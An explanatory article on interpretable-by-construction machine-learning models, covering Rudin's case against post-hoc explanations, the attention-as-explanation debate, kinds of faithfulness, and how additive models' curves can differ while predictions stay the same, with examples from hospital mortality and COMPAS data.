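# When interpretable-by-construction constraints misrepresent what a system computes

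## What interpretable-by-construction models are and what they promise

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function, fitted to examples, that turns inputs into an output. For instance, a hospital might use one to estimate how likely a newly admitted pneumonia patient is to die. The inputs would be facts about the patient, such as age, blood pressure, blood oxygen and any history of asthma, and the output would be a probability. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs match the records of past patients as closely as possible. The finished model may predict well, but it may also contain millions of these numbers. Researchers call such a model a black box because nobody can tell from looking at the numbers why it gave one patient a 4% risk of death and another 30%.

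One way to explain a model is to leave the black box alone and describe it afterwards with a separate method, which gives a post-hoc explanation. Some post-hoc methods measure how far the output moves when one input changes slightly, and others fit a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The alternative is to restrict the model's form before training so that people can read the model itself. Such a model is called interpretable by construction or, in much of the literature, "inherently" or "intrinsically" interpretable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separates the question of how a model works from the question of what else a user can learn from it. Only a readable model offers an answer to the first question.

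Either kind of explanation can be false. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. This may be the worst case, since the judge will act on it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness more practically, saying that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. For example, a doctor who learns that low oxygen drove a patient's score should get better at predicting the score of a similar patient with normal oxygen.

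### Five constraints

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the general recipe as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Loss}(f,z_i)+C\cdot\text{Penalty}(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{Constraint}(f)$$

Here *f* is the model, *z_i* is the record of patient *i*, and the loss measures how wrong the model is about that patient. The penalty grows as the model gets harder to read, and the number *C* sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to keep the penalty small. The constraint rules out whole families of functions from the start, leaving the hospital five to choose from.

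- An additive model has a separate curve for each input, and its score is the sum of the values on those curves, $f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$. A doctor can look at the curve for age and see exactly how much an age of 80 adds to the score.
- A monotonicity constraint keeps the prediction from moving in the wrong direction as one input rises and the others stay fixed. The hospital could require that a higher blood oxygen level never raise the predicted risk.
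- A decision tree arranges the inputs in a hierarchy of questions, where each answer settles which question comes next. The explanation for one patient is a path through the tree: over 65, low blood pressure, no asthma, therefore high risk.
- A concept bottleneck model first scores concepts that people have named, such as fluid around the lungs on a chest X-ray, and then computes its prediction from those scores. A doctor who disagrees with a score can overwrite it and see how the predicted risk changes.
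- Developers can also require a language model to write out reasoning before its answer, a text that researchers call a chain of thought. The doctor would then read a paragraph that weighs the patient's age against the oxygen reading and ends with an estimate of the risk.

These constraints differ in how much of the model they make interpretable. A doctor can work out every prediction of a short decision tree by hand, while a monotonicity constraint alone leaves most of the function as opaque as before. Rudin and colleagues therefore distinguish fully from partially interpretable models, and they usually prefer the former for tabular data. Size also matters, and Lipton argued that a deep tree, or a linear model with a great many inputs, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Written reasoning is probably the loosest of the five constraints, because it requires only that some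 text come before the answer. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) notes, citing earlier experiments, that this text is not always what produces the answer.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for building readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in a journal in 2019). Rudin's central argument is that "Explanations must be wrong." If a separate explanation matched the black box completely, it would be the same model, and a hospital could use it in place of the black box. If the hospital still needs both, they must differ somewhere, and the explanation is false wherever they differ.

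A low error rate does not help much, because the doctor cannot tell which patients the explanation is wrong for. An explanation that agrees with the black box for 90% of patients is still wrong for one in ten. Rudin concludes that the doctor can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

Even perfect agreement on outputs would not show that two models use the same inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But criminal history and age correlate with race in the data, so a model can use race to imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS never takes race as an input. Rudin argues that ProPublica's approximation could not show whether COMPAS depends on race, but does not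 claim to know that it doesn't.

Other post-hoc explanations give the user too little information. A heat map over a photograph shows which regions an image classifier relies on. Rudin prints two heat maps for the same photograph that look essentially identical, one showing the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute.

A readable model avoids these problems because it needs no separate explanation that could misdescribe it. Rudin gives the example of a list of three rules that an algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. Its true and false positive rates on that data are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.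 Anyone can apply the list by hand and see what it leaves out. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know that.

Later work often states the conclusion as a guarantee. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, write that models of this kind guarantee an explanation that exactly represents their internal logic. Also in 2026, Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, wrote that merging the explanation and the model "eliminates the need for faithfulness checks". Their definition of faithfulness shows why this seems to follow. They take the output of the model, φ(X), and compare it with the output that a simple rule *s* can compute from the explanation E(X), over all inputs:

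$$\text{Faith}=\int d\big(\phi(X),\,s(E(X))\big)\,dX$$

Here *d* is a measure of distance. If the explanation is the model, the distance is zero for every input and there is nothing left to check. Both papers make this claim in their introductions, but neither tests the guarantee. Billa and colleagues measure how well sixteen readable methods predict, and Kumar and Ahuja test post-hoc explanations.

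### What readability costs in accuracy

A readable model is of little use to the hospital if it predicts deaths badly. Rudin calls it a myth that models must sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable, at least when each input means something on its own, as age and blood pressure do. Part of the evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But by reading the models, the team found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Rudin and colleagues later conceded that very small models almost always lose some accuracy, but maintained that nobody has shown that interpretability reduces accuracy in general.

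Later benchmarks partly support this. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on twenty datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off. The results in *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) are less encouraging. It covers 51 datasets and includes the explainable boosting machine, a modern, mostly additive model. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the explainable boosting machine, even when the latter was tuned and several versions of it were combined. The same figure for LightGBM, a popular black box that adds up many trees, was 8.3%.

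The practical effect of a 14.4% lower error depends on how accurate the readable model already is. For yes-or-no outcomes, the benchmark's error is the share of pairs, each with one patient who died and one who survived, that a model ranks the wrong way round. If the readable model ranked 90% of pairs correctly, a black box with 14.4% less error would rank about 91.4% correctly. Many hospitals would accept that difference for a model they could read, although black-box models for tables have improved further since 2025. There is less agreement about images. Kumar and Ahuja say that readable models often do worse than black boxes, whereas Rudin and colleagues cite several image models that gained readability without losing accuracy.

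### The attention precedent

Jacovi and Goldberg replied to Rudin that a model's inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified", and that its explanations should undergo the same tests as post-hoc ones. They had attention particularly in mind. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has since built this demand into its definition of inherent interpretability, which lists conditions a model has to meet.

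Many neural networks that classified text in the 2010s used attention. These networks turn each position *t* in a text into a list of numbers, *h_t*. The attention layer gives each position a weight α_t, with the weights adding up to one, and the prediction depends only on the weighted sum Σ α_t h_t. The weights are part of the computation and are easy to print over the text as a heat map. Many papers presented them as showing which words led to the prediction.

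Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that reading in two ways. First, if attention shows importance, the weights should agree with other measures of importance. On film reviews, their rank correlation with one such measure was only about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Second, if the weights explain the prediction, changing them should change the prediction. In one negative review, the original heat map highlighted the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the model's output stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling that review's weights moved the output by a median of 0.006. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) found similar results on hospital text, where predictions stayed the same under alternative weights in a significant majority of cases.

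In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's finding of weak correlations but disputed their test with swapped weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without training a model to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. They found such models, but the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. They also gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On the task of recognising diabetes from discharge summaries, the original weights led to an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.753, and the alternative weights to 0.503. On a similar task about anaemia, there was no difference. They concluded that attention gives an explanation, but should not be taken as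 the only one.

This reply shows that attention weights are not arbitrary, but it does not give a doctor the reason for this patient's score, which the heat map seemed to offer. Later work has mostly agreed with the sceptics. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review, still holds that different sets of attention weights can produce the same output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes earlier experiments on transformers, the design behind today's language models, in which removing some prominent attention components barely affected performance.

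In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) count attention among many supposedly interpretable designs that turned out not to give faithful explanations. They argue that the designers had often constrained only part of the model. With attention, the weighted sum is readable, but the recurrent network that produces *h_t* has already mixed in information from other words, so a weight on position *t* is not a weight on the word at position *t*. Jain and Wallace's results are consistent with this explanation. When they used an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Madsen and colleagues describe a similar gap in neural modular networks, which answer a question by running a short program with steps such as "find" and "filter". People can read the program, but each step is a black box, with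 little guarantee that it does what its name suggests.

In both designs the constraint held as intended, but readers drew a further conclusion, about words or about what a step does, that the constraint did not guarantee. Rudin's three rules leave much less room for this error because they constrain the entire model. Even so, a reader can follow every step of a model and still be wrong about the patients it describes. Lipton recounts a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needs care would have treated them less. For someone who has to rely on a model's explanation, it is therefore more useful to ask which statements about the model its constraint guarantees than whether the model is interpretable by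 construction.

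## Stating what an explanation is supposed to be true of

Suppose the hospital's model predicts a high risk of death for a patient, and the explanation gives one reason, low blood oxygen. The patient also has low blood pressure, and the model predicts a high risk for anyone with either problem. One test of the explanation keeps the oxygen reading and sets everything else to normal values. The predicted risk stays high, so the explanation passes. Another test sets only the oxygen reading to normal. The explanation fails this test because the low blood pressure keeps the predicted risk high.

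Researchers use both kinds of test, called sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and neither is faulty here. "Low oxygen" can mean that the oxygen reading was enough to produce the prediction, which is true of this patient, or that the prediction depended on it, which is false. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) rewrote eight published measures of faithfulness in a common form and found that the disagreements among them are largely about what an explanation claims. They argue that a list of important inputs doesn't specify which claim it makes, so the people checking it have to choose one first and should base that choice on what the explanation is for.

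### Three claims

Readers of an interpretable model tend to draw three different claims from it, and each needs its own evidence.

- Causal faithfulness: the explanation correctly predicts how the output changes when someone changes the parts it names. If the curve for age adds 1.2 to the score at 80 and 0.4 at 60, changing the age from 80 to 60 should lower the score by 0.8.
- Semantic faithfulness: the human label on a part correctly and fully describes what that part encodes. A score with the label "fluid around the lungs" should reflect fluid and nothing else.
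- Match to the phenomenon: the model's structure corresponds to the structure of the thing it predicts. If the model adds one amount for age and another for oxygen, the two should also contribute separately to real patients' risk of dying.

An explanation can be true of a model but false of the phenomenon being modelled. In one pneumonia model, recording that a patient had asthma lowered the predicted risk, and the input did represent asthma, but asthma itself did not protect patients. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) observes that computer scientists typically want to understand the model, while experts in other sciences often want to understand the phenomenon.

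The same model can need different explanations for these two purposes. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared two versions of the Shapley value, a popular way of dividing a prediction among the inputs. They fitted a linear model to a health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years, and left body mass index out of it. In the version that they call true to the model, the share of input *i* is

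$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where β_i is the input's coefficient, x_i its value for this person and μ_i its average. Body mass index has no coefficient, so its share is zero. The version that they call true to the data gave body mass index a share anyway, because it correlates with inputs that the model does use, such as waist circumference.

Whether a ranking of inputs should be true to the model or true to the data depends on the question. Chen and colleagues reset loan applicants' highest-ranked inputs to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking that was true to the model, so a bank's customers would want that one. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the ranking that was true to the data recovered more of the 40. A biologist looking for genes to test would prefer that ranking, although a correlation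 does not show that a gene has any effect.

### Five conditions on the model's own parts

Guide Labs, a company that develops readable language models, published a definition in August 2026 that turns causal and semantic faithfulness into five conditions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents them together with a language model that computes the score of each possible next word *y* as a sum:

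$$\ell_y=\sum_c \phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of a named concept *c*, such as sports, and ρ(y) is the residual, which no named concept accounts for.

Three of the conditions concern causal faithfulness. Nativeness requires the parts an explanation names to belong to the computation that produces the output. ProPublica's imitation of COMPAS would fail this condition however closely their scores matched, because COMPAS does not run the imitation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) similarly distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps match too.

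Agreement requires the explanation to predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it. Suppose "sports" adds 2 to the score of the word "match". The explanation implies that switching "sports" off will lower that score by 2. A tester then switches it off, runs the model and compares the observed change, Δℓ_y, with the predicted one:

$$|\Delta\ell_y-\hat{\Delta}\ell_y|\le\xi$$

The tolerance ξ is the largest error the tester will accept. When the score is a plain sum of contributions, the error is zero.

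A test is valid only if training has prepared the model for the kind of change the tester makes. If someone sets a patient's blood pressure to zero, the output mostly reflects how the model extrapolates to patients unlike any in its training data. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised a similar objection to the swapped attention weights, because no trained model had produced them.

The other two conditions concern semantic faithfulness. Interpretation requires the description of each part to match what the part encodes. Coverage requires the named parts to account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the developer to report the rest as a residual. Without the coverage condition, a model could have ten perfectly labelled concepts that together make up only 3% of every prediction.

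Guide Labs illustrates the difference with a concept variable labeled "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender. Turning this variable down changes the output by exactly the predicted amount, so the explanation can meet all three causal conditions even though the label is incomplete. An auditor who searched the list of concepts for gender would find nothing and might conclude that the model doesn't use gender. Switching the variable on and off would not reveal this leakage, because the predicted effects are already correct.

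The two kinds of faithfulness therefore need to be judged differently. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human opinion to test whether an explanation reflects a model's reasoning. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the system reached its answers. This advice suits causal faithfulness, which a tester can check by changing parts of the model and running it. It cannot fully apply to labels, because only people can settle what "sports" means to them. Guide Labs asks whether people can recognise a concept from the model's evidence for it, which is a harder test than asking whether a given label looks reasonable.

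### What accuracy and faithfulness leave out

None of the five conditions mentions the patients. A model could meet all of them and still work quite differently from the disease it predicts. One might hope that high accuracy would rule this out, but Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that it cannot. They describe a chain:

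$$f\leftarrow h^*\leftarrow g^*$$

The model *h\** approximates the phenomenon *f*, and the explanation *g\** approximates the model. Reliability measures how well the model's outputs match what happens in the world, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measure uses the structure of the phenomenon, by which Oh and Jin mean its causes and mechanisms. Improving either score, or combining the two, therefore cannot show that the model has found them.

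The argument about post-hoc explanations also applies to readable models. Using a model that is its own explanation, as Rudin recommends, removes only the approximation between *g\** and *h\**. The link between the model and the phenomenon still rests on outcomes alone.

Oh and Jin work through three cases, each harder to detect than the one before. The first involves neural networks that earlier researchers had trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on laterality markers, the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The heat maps were faithful, because swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches did. But the markers predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The problem was exposed when the networks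 lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

Testing on new data would not reveal that a model relies on a proxy if the proxy holds everywhere. Suppose sick patients always lie differently on the table from healthy ones, in every hospital where anyone can test. A model that uses position then makes the same predictions as one that uses the disease. A sick patient who lay like a healthy one would distinguish the two models, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Researchers would instead have to edit an image or find a ward where staff position everyone the same way, and to do either they must already know something about the disease.

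In the last case there is no proxy, and the model matches the phenomenon on every possible input. Its structure may still differ from the phenomenon's, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. One calculator may multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up a table, and nobody could tell them apart by their answers. A scientist with a perfectly accurate and perfectly understood model may be right that its structure is also nature's. But a colleague whose equally accurate model has a different structure would have the same evidence and be wrong, so Oh and Jin conclude that the first scientist was right by luck.

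### Building the structure in

People who design readable models can reply by giving the model the right structure from the start, as De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) try to do in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*. An ordinary concept bottleneck model treats every concept as a direct cause of the answer. If it predicts lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough", a reader may infer that coughing less would lower the risk of cancer. De Felice and colleagues instead arrange the concepts in a graph of causes and effects, and the model computes each concept as a weighted sum of its direct causes.

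Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model can describe the real structure. They object that the designer assumed that structure before training, so the model did not discover it. De Felice and colleagues get their graph from a search algorithm that proposes links from data and a language model that consults background documents to settle the direction of links where the data leave it open. They prove that their design can approximate any function whatever graph it has, so in principle a model with the arrows in the wrong places could predict just as well, and accuracy may not reveal the error.

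A constraint is also limited in detail, since it can fix which parts a model has and how they connect, but not how each part works. De Felice and colleagues leave the weights in their sums to a neural network, which can choose different ones for every patient, and they say they do not claim to have found the true functions. They do claim that the graph and the approximated functions together are enough to predict the effects of interventions. Oh and Jin add that a model forced through the right parts can no longer substitute position for disease. This holds only if the part labeled "disease" encodes disease. If the network that computes that part has learned to use position instead, the graph is correct but the model still substitutes position for disease, now as a failure of semantic faithfulness.

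Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, is more optimistic about constraints. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, builds in the geometric rule that one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together. Kieval argues that when a constraint fits what scientists already know, it gives them some reason to think the model has picked up real structure, though later evidence can overturn it. This view is compatible with Oh and Jin's, because the support comes from the background knowledge. Kieval's argument gives less support to many readable models. For example, if a hospital chooses an additive model because doctors can read it, that choice gives no evidence about whether risks of death add up.

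### When a match is unnecessary

Not every user needs the model to match the phenomenon. The philosopher Durán (2025) defends computational reliabilism, the view that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's output because the algorithm is reliable, even if they don't know how it works. Oh and Jin agree when prediction is the only goal. For example, a hospital that wants to know how many intensive-care beds it will need next week can use any model with a good predictive record, including one that relies on a proxy.

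A model does not always have to resemble its target to help us understand it. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* compares machine-learning models with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move around a checkerboard according to how many of their neighbours are like them. No city works that way, yet the model shows that mild preferences can be enough to segregate a city. Sullivan adds that such models usually show only how something could happen, and that finding out whether it does takes evidence from outside the model.

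However, predicting a death rate is different from deciding whom to treat. The asthma model's low predictions were accurate only while those patients received extra care, so a hospital that acted on them could have made them false. The reliabilist defence works as long as acting on a prediction does not change the causes of the outcome, but many of the decisions for which people want explanations are meant to change those causes.

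### What each constraint guarantees

A constraint may also cover only one stage of a system. A concept bottleneck model has two:

$$x\xrightarrow{\ \phi\ }c\xrightarrow{\ \psi\ }y$$

Here *x* is an X-ray, *c* the concept scores and *y* the prediction. Usually the first stage, φ, is an opaque neural network and the second, ψ, is simple. A doctor who overwrites the fluid score can work out the new risk exactly, but cannot work out how moving the laterality marker on the image would change the risk. Guide Labs' language model has the same limit, since its concepts sit between an ordinary transformer and the final layer. The company says that its guarantee covers specified questions about the model, not every part of it.

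Ordinary training does not require a model's written reasoning to match its computation, so Guide Labs lists written reasoning as failing on agreement. Any connection between the two has to be measured. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes comparing how well an observer predicts the model's answer to an altered question with and without the explanation.

The table below assumes that each model obeys its constraint perfectly. No constraint guarantees a match to the phenomenon, so the last column gives the assumption a reader would have to defend with other evidence.

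| Constraint | Causal faithfulness | Semantic faithfulness | Match to the phenomenon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | Exact. Changing one input moves the score by the difference between two points on its curve. | Labels are the names of the inputs, and are as accurate as the records behind them. | Assumes that the real effects add up. |
| Monotonicity constraint | Direction only. The size of a change remains unknown. | Same as for an additive model. | Assumes that the real effect never reverses. |
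| Decision tree | Exact. Following the questions with the new value gives the new prediction. | Same as for an additive model. | Assumes that the order of the questions reflects something real. |
| Concept bottleneck model | Exact for changes to concept scores if the second stage is simple. No guarantee for changes to the original input. | No guarantee. A score may carry more than its name. | Assumes that the concepts act directly on the outcome. |
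| Chain of thought | No guarantee. The answer may not depend on the text. | No guarantee. The words may not describe anything in the computation. | Assumes that the written argument is correct about the world. |

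## Checking whether an additive model's curves are the only ones that fit

Written out in full, the hospital's additive model is

$$g(E[y])=b+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_D(x_D)$$

Here *E[y]* is the model's predicted average outcome for patients with these inputs, which in the hospital example is the probability of death, and *b* is a baseline. The link function *g* puts the probability on a scale where effects can add up without pushing it below 0 or above 1. For yes-or-no outcomes, *g* is usually the log-odds, log(*p*/(1−*p*)). Statisticians call each curve *f_j* a shape function. If the age curve is 0.8 higher at 80 than at 60, an 80-year-old's odds of dying are about 2.2 times those of a 60-year-old whose other inputs are the same.

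Statisticians fitted the first of these models in the 1980s with splines, which are smooth curves made from joined polynomial pieces. Their procedure, backfitting, adjusts one curve at a time to fit the error left by the others, and cycles through the inputs until the curves stop changing. The explainable boosting machine also cycles through the inputs, but it builds each curve from many small decision trees. Each tree uses a single input and corrects part of the remaining error. The resulting curves have steps, so they can jump. A neural additive model has a separate small neural network for each input and trains all the networks together.

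Whichever method the hospital uses, the plotted curves are exactly what the model computes. But they can mislead anyone who reads them as facts about patients, for example that the risk of dying climbs steeply after 70, because quite different curves might have fitted the data equally well.

### Changing the curves without changing the predictions

The simplest way to do this is to move a constant. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that for any number Δ,

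$$f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)=\big(f_1(x_1)+\Delta\big)+\big(f_2(x_2)-\Delta\big)$$

Two hospitals could therefore have models that make identical predictions, yet one plot would show every age raising the risk while the other showed every age lowering it. Centring fixes this by subtracting each curve's average over the training patients and adding that average to the baseline, so that a height of zero means an average contribution. A doctor who only compares two points on the same curve doesn't need centring, because shifting the whole curve up or down doesn't change the difference between them.

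More than a constant can move if the model also has terms that depend on two inputs at once. *SCAN* (2026) gives an example:

$$x_1+x_2+x_1x_2=-x_1+x_2+x_1(x_2+2)$$

Both sides are the same function, but the separate term for *x*₁ rises on the left and falls on the right. A stricter form of centring makes the terms unique here too.

Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, built centring into the networks. They refitted each model on ten random samples of the training data and measured how much the ten versions of a curve varied, relative to their height. On California Housing, a standard dataset of house prices, the variation was 0.045 for an ordinary neural additive model and 0.012 for their model, which also varied less on all nine datasets. Some of that gain may come only from removing arbitrary constants from the curves, because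 the measure counts a vertical shift as disagreement.

Centring does not help when inputs carry overlapping information, a problem that statisticians call concurvity. Suppose the hospital records both the oxygen pressure in a patient's blood, *p*, and the oxygen saturation, *s*, which is the share of haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Saturation follows pressure along a well-known curve, so *s* ≈ *h*(*p*) for most patients. Then for any number Δ,

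$$f_s(s)+f_p(p)\approx\big[f_s(s)+\Delta s\big]+\big[f_p(p)-\Delta h(p)\big]$$

Depending on Δ, the saturation curve can be steep, flat or reversed, with the pressure curve changing to compensate. Each version correctly predicts how its own score would change if only the saturation changed. These predictions differ between versions, but the data include too few patients with the same pressure and different saturation to choose between them.

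In *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023), the general definition is that there are functions *g_j*, not all zero, and a constant *c*, such that

$$c+g_1(x_1)+\dots+g_D(x_D)=0$$

for every record in the data. Anyone can then add any multiple of these functions to the curves without changing a single prediction. A table of correlations between the inputs can miss this. If *x*₁ is a bell-curve variable centred on zero and *x*₂ is its absolute value, the correlation between them is zero, yet the function |*x*₁| reproduces *x*₂ perfectly.

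More data can help when concurvity exists only in the sample. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes this case from concurvity in the population, which no amount of data can remove. If the curves are flexible enough, two of them can match on every training record by accident, and a larger sample may separate them. More flexible curves take more records to separate, so neural additive models are more prone to accidental matches than stiff splines.

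The flexibility allowed in a model's curves can change its practical conclusions. *Time-Series Analyses of Air Pollution and Mortality in the United States* estimated how daily deaths in 98 cities changed with ozone, using a spline to account for slow changes over time. With the more flexible of two splines, an extra 10 parts per billion of ozone was associated with 0.40% more deaths the next day (95% interval 0.27 to 0.56). With the stiffer spline, the estimate was 0.08% and its interval included zero. One plausible reason is that ozone rises and falls with the seasons, so the model can attribute the same deaths to either the ozone term or the time curve. The estimate for fine dust barely changed, at 0.39% and 0.40%.

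### Two explanations of the same simulated data

With real data nobody knows the true curves, so Zhang and colleagues took an example with a known formula. The inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Others depend on them, including *x*₅ = *x*₃² plus a little noise, and the outcome is

$$y=2x_1^2+x_5^3+2\sin(x_6)+\text{noise}$$

Only inputs 1, 5 and 6 appear in the formula. But *x*₅ is almost the square of *x*₃, so *x*₅³ is almost *x*₃⁶, and a curve for *x*₃ can replace the curve for *x*₅.

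The noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, so no model can have a typical error below 0.5. Averaged over five random seeds, neural additive models reached an error of 0.521 with all the inputs, 0.528 with inputs {1, 5, 6}, and 0.539 with inputs {1, 3, 6}. The last two differ by about as much as the results vary from seed to seed. Unlimited data would not make the gap much clearer, since replacing *x*₅³ with the best function of *x*₃ raises the lowest possible error only from 0.500 to about 0.502.

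Someone reading the {1, 3, 6} model would conclude that *x*₅ has no effect. If *x*₅ were a drug's dose and *x*₃ the patient's weight, which largely determined the dose, a doctor might decide that the dose did not matter.

The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways equally accurate models can differ. They may predict different classes for the same patient, or predict the same class from different inputs. Comparing predictions reveals only the first difference, so anyone who relies on the explanation also has to compare the curves.

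### Similar accuracy and contradictory curves on real data

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, tested how often this happens outside simulations. They used nine algorithms to fit additive models (GAMs) to ten datasets from medicine, criminal justice, finance and retail, with 457 to 284,807 records each, and repeated every fit on five random splits. The algorithms included two based on boosted trees (one of them the explainable boosting machine), splines, and the fused lasso, which penalises every change in a curve's height and so produces flat stretches. These four were almost equally accurate. Averaged over the datasets, they ranked the positive case above the negative one in 86.4% to 86.6% of pairs.

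The models' curves often disagreed. On the COMPAS dataset, which describes 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the spline model showed the risk of reoffending rising strongly with the length of a defendant's stay in jail, while the fused lasso showed no effect. For race, the spline and fused lasso curves showed a clear effect, but an equally accurate variant of the explainable boosting machine showed almost none. At each step, this variant picks whichever input reduces the error most instead of taking the inputs in turn, so it tends to ignore weak inputs that correlate with stronger ones.

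The flat curve for race accurately describes the sparse model, because changing a defendant's recorded race would barely change the model's score. But other inputs can carry the same information, so an auditor could not infer from the curve that the data contain no racial pattern. Chang and colleagues recommend the ordinary explainable boosting machine for this kind of audit because it spreads effects over more inputs and gives people something to investigate. They do not claim its race curve is closer to the real causes, and they say there is no easy way to tell.

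They also checked whether ignoring weak inputs harms small groups. The table shows the average loss on the COMPAS data, where lower is better.

| Group | Defendants | Ordinary version | Sparse version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.49% |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | +0.72% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | −0.02% |
| Other | 343 | 0.542 | 0.550 | +1.45% |
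| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.48% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.26% |

The largest increase is based on 31 people, and the smallest group did better under the sparse version, so these figures alone are weak evidence, but two other results show a similar pattern. Removing race from the ordinary version raised the loss by 6.08% for Asian defendants and by only 0.10% overall. On a census dataset about incomes, the sparse version's loss was 5.27% higher overall and 19.05% higher for the 271 people whose race the census recorded as "other". It seems likely that sparse models can fail small groups without much effect on overall accuracy, though the size of the harm is uncertain.

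### Jumps that come from the records or from the algorithm

The choice of algorithm also affects which oddities in the data a reader sees. Chang and colleagues studied the intensive-care records of 24,508 patients. One input measured how well the lungs move oxygen from the air into the blood. In both the explainable boosting machine and the fused lasso, the risk of death dropped sharply when this input was exactly 332. No biological process would explain a drop at so precise a value. According to Chang and colleagues, staff often did not take this measurement for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled the gaps with the average, 332. Like the low risk for asthma patients, the pattern was in the records but did not describe patients' health.

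The spline model could not represent such a narrow drop, so it bent the curve between about 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk of patients in that range. It was only slightly less accurate, ranking 82.8% of pairs correctly against 83.4% for the other two models. A hospital that had only the spline would have seen a smooth, believable curve with no sign of the filled-in values.

Detail in a curve can also come from the algorithm, so the method that shows more of it isn't always the one to trust. On the same records, the tree-based curves for systolic blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think these dips are probably real, because doctors treat patients more aggressively once they cross such thresholds. But one of their own tests weakens this interpretation. They kept the real patients, replaced the outcomes with simulated ones that followed a smooth curve,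 and refitted the models. The tree-based models still showed a jump at 225 and a drop at 175, though the smooth curve had neither.

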